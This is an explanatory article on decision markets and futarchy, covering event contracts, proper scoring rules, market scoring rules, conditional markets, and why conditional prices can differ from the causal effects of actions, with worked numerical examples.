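# Decision markets and predictions conditional on chosen actions

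## Prediction markets, scoring rules and the problem of choosing between actions

A decision market is a way of choosing between actions by betting on their results. Traders bet on what will happen if the decision maker takes each available action, and the decision maker then uses the prices to choose one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later designed a system of government based on them, called futarchy. Firms, public agencies and cryptocurrency organisations have since tried versions of decision markets. The same theory applies whenever someone asks a forecaster "what will happen if I do this?" and acts on the answer, whether the forecaster is a crowd of traders, a single expert or an AI model.

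Decision markets grew out of prediction markets, which are used to forecast events but not to choose actions. Most of the trouble with decision markets arises because the forecasts help determine which action is taken, and only the forecasts about that action can later be checked.

### Event contracts and their prices

The basic contract in a prediction market pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, give the example of a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election, bought for 8 cents on the online market Polymarket. It paid a dollar when he won.

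If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a trader who thinks the event has a 40 per cent chance expects to gain by buying at 30 cents or selling at 50. Her trades push the price towards 40 cents. People therefore read a settled price of 30 cents as a 30 per cent chance, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, treat as safe enough for typical uses. Early results encouraged this reading. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, came closer than major opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8.

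Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose traders care only about expected profit, and each puts their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. If a "yes" contract costs 75 cents and the matching "no" contract costs 25, the two sides balance only when three times as much money goes on "yes" as on "no". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means 75 per cent of the traders put the chance above 0.75. The price does not determine how far above or below 0.75 the traders' beliefs lie, so the average belief could be anywhere from about 0.56 to about 0.94. For a price π the range runs from π² to 2π − π². It is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

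In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski that traders who stake everything on any small advantage are the extreme case. Traders with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same, bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals their average belief, weighted by wealth if richer and poorer traders hold different beliefs. For other common attitudes to risk, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs spread over about ten points, and the gap grew with wider disagreement. This seems to answer Manski well enough for most purposes, but it concerns only whether prices reflect traders' average belief, which can be wrong.

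In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) compared over 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, with outcomes. Events with higher prices did happen more often, and prices grew more accurate as a market neared its close. But low prices were much less accurate. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 per cent of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern, which also appears in horse racing, the favourite–longshot bias. Its size is uncertain. In 588 million Polymarket trades, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, with a margin of error that includes zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4 per cent. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the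 fit between prices and frequencies also varies with the subject, the time left to run and the size of the trade. It is therefore reasonable to read a price of 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60 per cent, but prices as low as 3 cents are too unreliable to read this way.

A further limit, which matters more for decisions, is that a bet needs someone on the other side. If one engineer knows something about a project and everyone else is aware that they know nothing about it, nobody will bet against the engineer, and the price will never reflect what the engineer knows. Hanson calls this the thin market problem. A company may well face it when asking about one of its own investments.

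### Paying one forecaster for accuracy

The older alternative to a prediction market is to pay a forecaster directly using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if a forecaster maximises her expected payment by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report lowers her expected payment. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because she earns the same whatever she reports.

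The obvious formula, paying a forecaster in dollars whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. She expects to earn $0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if she reports 0.7, but $0.70 if she claims to be certain of rain.

The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, removes the temptation by charging for confidence. For a forecast p and an outcome w,

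S(p, w) = 2p(w) − Σ p(k)²,

where p(w) is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome and the sum runs over all possible outcomes k. With a report of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry, the sum is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The forecaster receives 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it does not. The same arithmetic for other reports gives:

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score if she believes 0.7 |
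|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the forecaster reports a probability of r, her expected score is 0.58 − 2(r − 0.7)². It is highest when she reports her actual belief, 0.7, and any other report lowers it by twice the square of the report's distance from 0.7.

This assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment, not its riskiness, and has no other stake in whether it rains. It also relies on two facts that go unstated because they are obvious: her forecast does not change the weather, and everyone will see tomorrow's weather whatever she predicts.

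### Paying many forecasters in turn

A scoring rule works with a single expert. With ten it produces ten different forecasts, ten bills and no agreed way of combining the answers. Hanson's market scoring rule deals with this by letting forecasters share one rule in sequence. There is always a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one:

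payment = S(new forecast, w) − S(previous forecast, w).

Each person thus earns money for improving on the previous forecast and loses money for making it worse. Since she cannot change the previous forecast, her best report is the same as it would be under the plain scoring rule.

Suppose the rain market opens at 0.5, a forecast that scores 0.50 either way. A trader who moves it to 0.7 gains 32 cents if it rains and loses 48 cents if it stays dry. If she believes the 0.7, she expects to make 8 cents. A second trader then moves the forecast to 0.9 and stands to gain 16 cents or lose 64. If it rains, the market's sponsor pays the two of them 48 cents in all, the same amount a single forecaster would have earned by moving from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the total cost depends only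 on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part, because the payments in between cancel. The sponsor can therefore fix the maximum loss in advance. In the popular logarithmic version, the score is b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If b is $100 and two outcomes start at even odds, the sponsor can lose at most about $69.

A market scoring rule can look like an exchange. The sponsor runs a program that always quotes a price for the one-dollar contracts and raises it as people buy. A trader who buys until the price reaches 70 cents has in effect reported a probability of 0.7. The lone engineer can bet against the program without a second trader, which solves the thin market problem but requires the sponsor to provide a subsidy.

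A trader who can come back later might still bet against her own information, let the false price mislead others, and then profit by correcting it. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, call this bluffing. They found that under the logarithmic rule, the incentive to bluff depends on how the traders' information is related. If the question is whether a factory used good materials, and each trader knows only whether her own purchase broke, then prompt, honest betting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. If the question is who wins an election, and each trader knows her own vote, honest betting is not an equilibrium. Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming myopic traders, who maximise the expected payment for their current report and ignore its effect on their later trades.

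### Choosing between actions

All of this concerns one future. A choice involves several. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, take a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and asks an expert how each would turn out. The answer is a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome:

| | Profit | Loss |
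|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row is a complete forecast that a scoring rule can reward, and the company needs both rows because it can judge solar's two-in-three chance of a profit only by comparing it with wind's chance. Once the company has invested in solar, it will learn whether solar made a profit but never what wind would have done. The expert could therefore have written anything in the wind row without being proved wrong. Hanson originally suggested running one market per action and refunding all bets on the actions not taken.

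The table also leaves the word "if" ambiguous. The chance of a profit if the company invests in solar can mean the conditional probability P(profit given solar), which is how often profit occurs among the cases where the company chooses solar, for whatever reasons. It can also mean the probability of a profit when someone imposes solar from outside, regardless of the company's reasons. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this second probability is P(profit given do(solar)).

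Vitamin D shows how much a conditional probability can differ from the do() quantity. *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, a review, puts the risk of death among people with the lowest blood levels at about 30 to 70 per cent above that of people with the highest. *Serum 25(OH)D levels and mortality risk among middle-aged and elderly populations*, which followed a group of Americans for a median of eight and a half years, found roughly half the death rate at the highest levels, even after adjusting for age, smoking, weight, income and existing disease. So P(death given high vitamin D) is lower than P(death given low vitamin D). Trials that assign the supplement at random come much closer to the do() quantity. *Vitamin D Supplementation and Mortality in Older Adults* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2020) pooled 51 such trials with 89,977 participants and found a risk of death 0.98 times that of the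 comparison groups, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.04.

The likely reason is that vitamin D levels reflect general health. *Vitamin D and mortality* lists obesity, inflammation, inactivity and poor nutrition as conditions associated with both low vitamin D and early death, and notes that illness may itself lower the level. Some pooled trials do show a modest reduction in deaths, however, and *Vitamin D Status and Mortality* objects that one of the largest trials enrolled few people who were low in the vitamin. Still, a life insurer setting a premium needs the observed difference, half the death rate, whereas someone deciding whether to buy the pills needs the estimated effect of taking them, which is 2 per cent fewer deaths or perhaps no reduction.

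A decision maker is in the same position as the person wondering about the pills, and faces two separate problems. The first is that the forecast may not measure the effect of the action. If bets pay out according to what happens after the company chooses solar, traders will estimate P(profit given solar). But if the company would choose solar only after learning privately that a subsidy was coming, the choice itself is good news about profits, and the forecast will overstate what solar contributes. The second problem is that the payment may not reward honesty. The quadratic score gave a forecaster reason to be honest when the forecast could not affect the weather or stop anyone from observing it. An expert on solar and wind can influence both what happens and what is observed, because a pessimistic enough forecast for wind will keep the company from choosing it, and that forecast will then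 never be scored.

Either difficulty can arise without the other. An honest expert who answers the question as the bet defines it will report P(profit given solar), which may be the wrong quantity. If the company has no private information, the two probabilities are equal, but an expert may still earn more by misreporting them.

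## How a decision market works, from contract to decision

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. It wants to keep the shops open, so it decides in advance to measure the outcome by the share of shops on the street that have a tenant two years after the decision. An independent surveyor will do the counting.

A trader, Ana, pays $100 into the market's bank. The bank splits each dollar into two assets, "$1 if adopted" and "$1 if rejected". The bank takes no risk, because the council will either adopt or reject the plan, so exactly one of the two assets will pay. Ana can now bet $100 on what will happen if the street closes to cars, and the same $100 on what will happen if it stays open.

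Ana bets by buying or selling an asset that pays the outcome measure in dollars, so it pays 87 cents if 87 per cent of the shops have tenants. This asset also has an "if adopted" and an "if rejected" version, and each can be bought only with the matching kind of dollar. The "if adopted" version costs 0.82. Ana expects 88 per cent of the shops to have tenants if the plan goes ahead, so she buys 100 of them for 82 "if adopted" dollars and keeps the other 18. She thinks the "if rejected" price of 0.80 is reasonable, so she doesn't spend her "if rejected" dollars.

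Trading lasts two weeks. The council takes the average price over the second week, so that a burst of trades in the last few minutes cannot decide the outcome. Its decision rule is to adopt the plan if the "if adopted" average is at least 0.02 higher than the other. The averages are 0.85 and 0.80, so the council closes the street.

Every "if rejected" asset is now worthless, and every "if adopted" dollar becomes an ordinary dollar. Someone who traded only in the "if rejected" market still holds all their "if adopted" dollars, so they get their whole stake back. Ana takes out her $18 and waits. If the surveyor finds tenants in 87 per cent of the shops, her assets pay $87 and she ends with $105. If the figure is 78 per cent, she ends with $96. If the council had rejected the plan, she would have got her $100 back. The "if rejected" price of 0.80 can't be checked against an outcome, because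 the plan was adopted.

Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, explains why people should pay in conditional dollars. Write x for the outcome measure and A for adoption. "$1 if adopted" is worth P(A), the chance of adoption. The asset that pays x if adopted is worth P(A) × E[x | A], where E[x | A] is the expected outcome given adoption. The price is the second value divided by the first:

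P(A) × E[x | A] ÷ P(A) = E[x | A].

If traders give the plan a 30 per cent chance, the two assets are worth 25.5 and 30 cents in ordinary money, and the price is 0.85. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, they are worth 51 and 60 cents, and the price is still 0.85.

A simpler arrangement gives the same estimate in theory. People trade ordinary cash for the asset, and the exchange cancels all trades in the market for the action not taken. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described this version in a 2014 post for the Ethereum Foundation. In his version, the organization adopts the policy whose market has the higher average price.

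### Why an ordinary price will not do

A price that already exists can be a poor guide to a decision, because traders anticipate the decision. Consider a company's board that promises to replace the chief executive if the share price falls below $50. If traders thought a replacement would help, they would pay more for the shares as the price approached $50, and it might never fall far enough. The price would reflect both how badly the chief executive is doing and how likely the board is to act, and the board could not tell the two apart.

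The same problem came up in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when economists proposed bonds that turn into shares if a bank gets into trouble. Some wanted a low share price to trigger the conversion. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) gives an example with a trigger at $5. Suppose the shares are worth $3.50 without a conversion and $5.50 with one. If traders expect the conversion, they will pay $5.50, which is above the trigger, so no conversion happens. If they expect no conversion, they will pay $3.50, and the conversion happens. Neither expectation can be correct, so the shares have no stable price.

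A conversion can also reduce the value of the shares, if the bondholders receive enough of them. Suppose the shares are worth $5.50 and a conversion would lower their value by $2. If they trade at $5.50, the bonds don't convert and the price is correct. If they trade at $3.50, the bonds convert, which lowers the shares' value to $3.50 and makes that price correct too. A healthy bank could therefore convert its bonds only because traders expected it to.

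Davis and colleagues tested this on 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. Ten traders in each market bought and sold an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8, and a conversion was the right decision if that value was below $5. When no conversion was possible, prices settled about 20 cents from the underlying value. With an automatic trigger, the decision was wrong 58 per cent of the time when a conversion added $2 and the underlying value was between $4.40 and $4.99, and 67 per cent of the time when a conversion removed $2 and the underlying value was between $5.00 and $5.59.

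In other sessions, students playing a regulator saw the price and decided for themselves. When conversion added value, the price was ambiguous, since $5.50 could mean a healthy bank or a weak one for which traders already expected conversion. The students were wrong in half of the cases just above $5 and about a third of those just below it. When conversion removed value, a regulator could in theory work out the right decision from the price, yet the students still got 45 per cent of the cases just above $5 wrong.

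The experimenters then added a second market, in tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted. In principle, traders' share and ticket prices together show the underlying value. If the shares cost $6 and a ticket costs 95 cents, traders expect a conversion, and the underlying value must be about $4. If the shares cost $6 but a ticket costs 5 cents, the value is about $6. In the experiment, the tickets made prices somewhat more accurate and confined the mistakes to a narrower range of values, but did little to reduce the total number of mistakes.

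In conditional markets, traders estimate the missing numbers directly. For the bank worth $3.50, shares "if converted" should cost $5.50 and shares "if not converted" should cost $3.50, however likely traders think conversion is. The regulator can read the bank's condition from the second price and the effect of converting from the difference between the two. Davis and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so their experiment is good evidence that ordinary prices make poor triggers, but not that conditional prices would do better. The disappointing result with tickets is a reason for some caution, because in theory that extra market should also have been enough.

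### Advice, share prices and combinations

The council in the example bound itself to follow the prices, but it could have run an advisory market and made the decision itself. The Iowa Electronic Markets provided something like this for the 1996 US presidential election. Their prices could be combined to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Bill Clinton. Hanson reports that traders always expected some other candidate to win more votes than Bob Dole, whom the party nominated anyway. An advisory market is easier to introduce because nobody has to give up any power, but it is more exposed to decision selection bias, the gap between a conditional price and an action's effect that arises when the choice reveals something about the outcome.

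A company's share price can serve as the outcome measure, so the company doesn't need a specially designed one. Boards are slow to remove bad chief executives, and in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (2007), Hanson notes that chief executives often nominate the people who oversee them. He imagines a company, OldTek, with two markets in its shares. Trades in one count only if the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the other count only if the chief executive stays. The board must act if the "leave" price is clearly higher. One possible test is whether the highest offer to buy in the "leave" market is above the lowest offer to sell in the "stay" market for 90 per cent of the quarter's last week.

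Using the share price also shortens the wait. If a trader buys OldTek shares on condition that the chief executive leaves, the trader owns ordinary shares as soon as that happens and can sell them the next day. MetaDAO and other crypto organisations use the prices of their own tokens in much the same way. But a share price measures only what other traders think is good for shareholders.

A public body usually has no share price, so it must define another measure of success. For a central bank, Hanson suggests adding up economic growth minus unemployment minus inflation over the next forty quarters, with a further deduction for sudden changes. Each week there would be three markets, one each for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged. The bank would raise or lower rates if the price in the market for that change stayed above the price in the market for no change.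 The final payment would come ten years later.

Combinatorial markets replace refunds with bets on combinations of events. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, uses the example of a government that wants to know whether moving troops would make a war more likely. One dollar splits into four assets, one for each combination. Suppose they have these prices:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Troops move | 12 cents | 28 cents |
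| Troops stay | 30 cents | 30 cents |

The top row adds up to 40 cents, so traders think a troop movement has a 40 per cent chance, and the chance of war given a movement is 12 ÷ 40, or 30 per cent. The chance of war if the troops stay is 30 ÷ 60, or 50 per cent. Someone who buys the 12-cent asset with cash is betting on the movement as well as the war, and loses the money if the troops stay. To bet only on the chance of war given a movement, she has to pay with "$1 if troops move", as Ana did with her "if adopted" dollars.

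Bets on combinations of outcomes are useful when several questions are related, because a trader can bet on exactly the connection she knows about. But ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers and thirty have more than a billion, far too many for buyers and sellers to find each other. Combinatorial markets therefore tend to rely on a subsidised market scoring rule.

### The cost of money that may be refunded

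A refund protects traders from losing money on an action that nobody takes. But they also earn nothing for being right about that action, even though their money was tied up in the market.

Suppose a trader finds an asset that costs $100 and is really worth $105. She expects to make $5 in an ordinary market, but only 50 cents in a conditional market for an action with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen. If the decision is a year away and she could have earned 4 per cent interest elsewhere, the bet costs her at least $4. She will not trade to correct the price, and neither will anyone else who does the same calculation.

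More generally, let p be the chance that the decision maker takes the action, r the yearly interest rate, d the years until the decision and s the further years until the bet pays. The money is tied up for d years in any case and for s more only if the action goes ahead, so the expected interest cost is r(d + ps). For a mispricing of m, the expected gain is pm. The bet is worth making only if

m > r(d/p + s).

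The wait for the decision counts 1/p times over, which is ten times for an action with a 10 per cent chance. At 4 per cent interest, the smallest mispricing worth correcting is:

| Wait for the decision | Further wait for payment | Smallest mispricing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 3.3% |
| 1 month | 2 years | 11.3% |
| 1 year | none | 40% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 48% |

This is one reason to prefer quick decisions and outcome measures that settle soon. The two-year figures are somewhat pessimistic, since a trader may be able to sell the asset at a better price before it pays out.

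Better design removes much of the interest cost. Hanson proposes that people bet with shares in an index fund or inflation-linked bonds, which keep earning a return while they are in the market. Splitting also helps, because a trader who has put up $100 to bet on the likely action also has 100 "if adopted" dollars for the unlikely one, which she can bet at no extra cost.

The cost of research is harder to avoid. If finding out what a policy would do takes $1,000 worth of work, and the policy has a 10 per cent chance of passing, a trader needs to expect $10,000 in profit if it passes to cover that cost. Hanson accepts that people who see merit in unpopular proposals may have too little to gain from betting on them, but points out that every political system has this problem, and suggests that they try their ideas on a smaller scale first. When hardly anyone trades, a good proposal would usually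 fail and the existing policy would stay in place. That seems tolerable for a government whose existing policy is decent, but less so for an organisation that has to choose between several untried options.

### From decision markets to futarchy

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates the first public version of decision markets to a post of 25 April 1996. The article "Decision Markets" followed in 1999 and was about using markets for advice. Slides for a talk that October, also called *Decision Markets* (1999), propose that markets estimate things like the crime rate given gun control, competing with the academics, journalists and campaigners who supply such estimates now.

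A year later, in the short manifesto *Futarchy* (2000), Hanson extended the idea from advice to government. He proposed that a policy should become law whenever a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase national welfare. Voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and traders would judge which policies increase it. The longer paper went through several versions between 2000 and its journal publication in 2013, and by 2007 it included answers to thirty-three objections.

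The argument rests on the claim that democracies adopt bad policies mainly because they fail to use what somebody already knows. Markets are good at drawing out this knowledge, and Hanson thinks people can tell a prosperous country from a miserable one well enough to settle the bets. The outcome measure would start as gross domestic product (GDP) and later include factors such as lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. One simple version takes the square root of each year's GDP, so that an extra billion counts for less in a rich year than in a poor one, and gives slightly less weight to distant years.

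Hanson suggests charging a fee of perhaps $100,000 to make a proposal and refunding ten times that amount if the proposal passes. Without a fee, everyone would have to keep watching an endless stream of proposals. The conditional prices leave out the effort of examining a proposal, because people have already made that effort by the time of the decision, whether or not the proposal passes. Each proposal would also name a short period during which the market could approve it.

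Small price differences can arise by chance, so the market must "clearly" favour a proposal. For example, the difference might have to stay at least twice the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, in both markets, for two weeks. This would block most ordinary decisions, such as whether to build a stadium, because their individual effects on national welfare are too small to see. Traders could instead approve a general policy for stadiums that uses separate markets to judge each one by its profits or its effect on the region. They could also relax the rules themselves, for instance by approving a new procedure with a lower fee.

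A second market could veto a proposal that the first approved. The first estimates welfare as the law defines it today, and the second as the law will define it in, say, a year. Suppose the definition leaves out clean rivers, and a proposal would raise measured welfare by polluting them. Traders who expected representatives to correct the omission within the year could bet against the proposal in the second market and stop it. Courts would enforce constitutional rights and reject proposals that tamper with the measurement of welfare.

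### Whether values and beliefs come apart

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2007 that he would bet against futarchy, because he did not think values and beliefs could "be so easily separated". The difficulty appears when someone has to define welfare. Whether the definition should include forest area, for example, depends on why people want forests. If they want forests only to prevent floods, the definition should count flood damage and leave traders to estimate how forests affect it. If they want forests for their own sake, it should include forest area. Many voters will never have asked themselves why they want forests. Even GDP is included mostly because people believe that richer countries are better places to live, and a market in future GDP cannot test that belief.

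Hanson's case does not require a perfect separation of values from information. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he says that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it combines information. Representatives would build the definition gradually. They would start with something like GDP, compare each proposed revision with the existing definition on real or imagined choices where the two disagree, and keep the one whose mistakes are more tolerable. The definition could also count some actions as good or bad in themselves. Part of Cowen's point still holds under this procedure, since people would discover what they value by looking at what their stated values imply.

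Hanson also admits, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, that legislators would make errors in defining welfare. He argues that they already make these errors, along with many about the effects of policies, and that futarchy would reduce the second kind. In the worst case, representatives who wanted a particular road would write a large bonus for it into the definition of welfare, traders would have to approve the road, and the country would be back to something like ordinary democracy.

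That reply answers the charge that futarchy is impossible, but it may understate the harm a faulty definition can do. Ordinary governments pursue many vague goals, none of them very efficiently. A futarchy would favour any policy that raises the official number, including one that raises only the error in it. Hanson recognises this danger and replies that firms face it whenever they pay managers by results, and mostly cope. But firms can fire a manager who hits the target in a way nobody wanted. Futarchy's main protection is a veto, which works only if traders notice the problem in time and expect the legislature to fix it within a year.

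## Why a conditional price can differ from the effect of an action

Following conditional prices can lead to the wrong action even when the outcome measure is sensible and the traders are honest. This happens most easily in advisory markets, because the decision maker often knows things that the traders don't.

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be in a good state or a bad one. Under its current chief executive, it is worth 120 in the good state and 80 in the bad one. A new chief executive would add 5 in either state, so the board should always replace the incumbent. The board can see which state the firm is in. The traders can't, but they know how the board tends to act in each state. It keeps the incumbent with probability 0.9 in the good state but only 0.2 in the bad one, because it looks for someone to blame when things go badly.

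| | Board keeps incumbent | Board dismisses incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, with the good state | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Probability, with the bad state | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Chance of the good state, given the decision | 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 82% | 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 11% |
| Firm's value in the good and bad states | 120 and 80 | 125 and 85 |
| Conditional price | 112.7 | 89.4 |

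If someone imposed the decision without looking at the state, the firm would be worth 100 on average with the incumbent and 105 with a replacement, so a dismissal would add 5. But the price conditional on keeping the incumbent is 23.3 higher than the price conditional on dismissal, because decision selection bias adds 12.7 to the first and subtracts 15.6 from the second.

The traders are right to price shares "if dismissed" at 89.4, because anyone who paid 105 would lose 15.6 on average each time the board dismissed someone. The price of 89.4 is also right for an investor valuing the firm after a dismissal, just as the observed death rate was right for the life insurer.

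### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the outcome causes the action, which is called reverse causation. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) imagines a market on whether carbon dioxide emissions will rise over ten years, conditional on a treaty to reduce them. Traders might think a rise is more likely with the treaty than without it because they expect the treaty to backfire. But they might also think so because they expect rising emissions to change the climate in frightening ways until voters demand a treaty, even if the treaty itself would do nothing.

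Careful dates can rule out reverse causation, in which the outcome affects the action. If traders bet on a firm's share price in two years, and the bets count only if the board dismisses the chief executive this month, the later price cannot cause the earlier dismissal. But careful dates cannot rule out a common cause, which affects both the action and the outcome. A recession could lead the board to dismiss its chief executive this month and also hold down the share price for the next two years. In the example above, the state of the firm is a common cause.

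*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows that a common cause can mislead even when no trader or voter has private information. In its example, Hillary Clinton runs against Jeb Bush for US president, and traders bet on whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack on the United States under each of them. Everyone knows that the choice of president does not affect whether North Korea attacks, and that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. In four of them Kim Jong-un stays in power, and in three a rebel who would never launch an attack replaces him.

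| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Kim falls | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| Chance of attack, given the winner | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Chance of attack if someone imposes the winner | 2/7 | 2/7 |

The market would make Bush look safer only because he wins more often in the scenarios where Kim falls. One reader objected that the gap would vanish if people learned Kim's fate before the election, because the chance of an attack would then be one half under either candidate if Kim had survived, and zero if he had fallen. Anders_H answered that the problem arises when people trade earlier, setting a price before news arrives that affects both the vote and the chance of an attack.

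The action may also reveal what the decision maker is like. In 2022 a play-money market implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it did not. Dynomight thinks that most of the difference probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft fighting each other. But nobody knew exactly how aggressive NATO's leaders were, and a no-fly zone would have suggested that they were bolder than they seemed, and so more likely to take other risks, such as sending in tanks. Dynomight's other example is a firm with a terrible chief executive and a new billionaire owner, who is rumoured to hate the chief executive and to intend to ruin the firm out of spite. Dismissing the chief executive would help the firm, but it would also confirm the rumour, so the price conditional on dismissal is low.

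On a causal diagram, the billionaire's spite is a common cause, just as a recession is. In practice it is harder to adjust for, because statisticians can measure a recession but a private intention may leave no record.

A conditional price can differ from an action's effect even if the decision maker cares only about how well the action works. In *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024), the blogger philh imagines a law that would affect the chance of 100,000 Americans buying a certain brand of shoe. Without the law, the chance is 5 per cent. The law would add either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal odds, and the president will commission a study and sign only if it finds the increase would be 5 points. Traders should therefore put the chance at 10 per cent if the law passes. But if the president signed without the study, the chance would be 9 per cent.

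Filtering proposals has a similar effect. Dynomight supposes that a blogger invites banned commenters to appeal, and an assistant passes on only the appeals it judges to have at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Traders bet on whether each appeal would succeed if the blogger read it. Even an appeal that looks hopeless should trade at 80 per cent or more, because the blogger will read it only if the assistant gives it at least that chance. A reader pointed out that this assumes the traders know no more than the assistant. If some traders know more, they can sell bets on the appeals that will fail, and anyone who buys everything below 80 per cent will lose money.

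Epidemiologists deal with a common cause by comparing like with like, and a market can copy them. In the North Korean example it would need separate prices for an attack with and without Kim in power. Under Clinton these would be 1/2 and 0. Weighting them by the chances that Kim stays or falls gives

1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7,

which is the right answer, and the sum for Bush is the same. The method needs a full list of the common causes, and someone has to define each of them well enough to settle bets. Each further yes-or-no cause also doubles the number of markets. Adjusting for the wrong thing can also do harm. If a dismissal affects the outcome partly by changing the firm's strategy, then holding the strategy fixed removes part of the effect that the board wants to know. Neither Anders_H nor Dynomight recommends the method.

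### Hanson's remedies and what they assume

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson dates his first discussion of this problem to a talk he gave in October 1999. In slides from 2002, he called it "decision selection bias" and warned that if traders expect the decision maker to use information the traders lack, advice based on the prices may contradict what the traders themselves know.

The slides illustrate this with a board that knows exactly what the firm would be worth under each choice and always picks the better one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with probability 0.6 the firm would be worth 90 if the board kept the chief executive and 100 if it dismissed them. With probability 0.4, the values would be 120 and 110. Traders who know only these odds should prefer dismissal, which has an expected value of 104, compared with 102 for keeping. But the board will dismiss in the first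 case and keep in the second, so the conditional prices are 100 for dismissing and 120 for keeping. A board this well informed can ignore the prices, but they would mislead shareholders who tried to make the decision themselves.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes his own version as a worst case. When he tried other relationships between the two values, the prices rarely pointed to the wrong choice. This is mildly reassuring, but it applies to boards that always choose correctly. It is little help in estimating how often real boards dismiss people because of bad news that the boards have not shared. In the first example, the board's fairly ordinary habits were enough to reverse the ranking.

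Hanson argues that conditional prices and causal effects differ only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. The problem to avoid is information arriving after the prices are set but before the decision is made, and in two papers published in 2006 he suggested several ways to avoid it.

The decision maker can publish what it knows, or people with access to its information can trade. If directors who know the state trade until the prices reflect it, the prices in the good state will be 120 conditional on keeping the chief executive and 125 conditional on dismissal. In the bad state they will be 80 and 85, so the price conditional on dismissal is higher by 5 in both states. The second remedy works only if the law and the firm allow insiders to trade, and if those insiders have enough money to move the prices, would rather make a profit than protect their chief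 executive, and trade before anyone relies on the prices.

Another remedy is to announce when the decision will happen and use the prices from a short period just before it, so that traders need not worry about what might come out later. Hanson also suggests paying more for information just before that period, so that any news comes out in time. This would help in the North Korean example if people learned Kim's fate before the final prices. It would not help the firm in the first example, whose board already has its private information, unless the insiders also trade. If nobody can fix the date, Hanson proposes a new set of markets before each possible date, with "wait and decide later" as one of the options, though each of those markets would need traders.

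Hanson and Anders_H both suggest going further and letting the market make the decision, so that no board can bring its own information to it. Critics dispute whether this removes the difference between the conditional price and the action's effect, and have used trick coins and a giant bronze bull as counterexamples.

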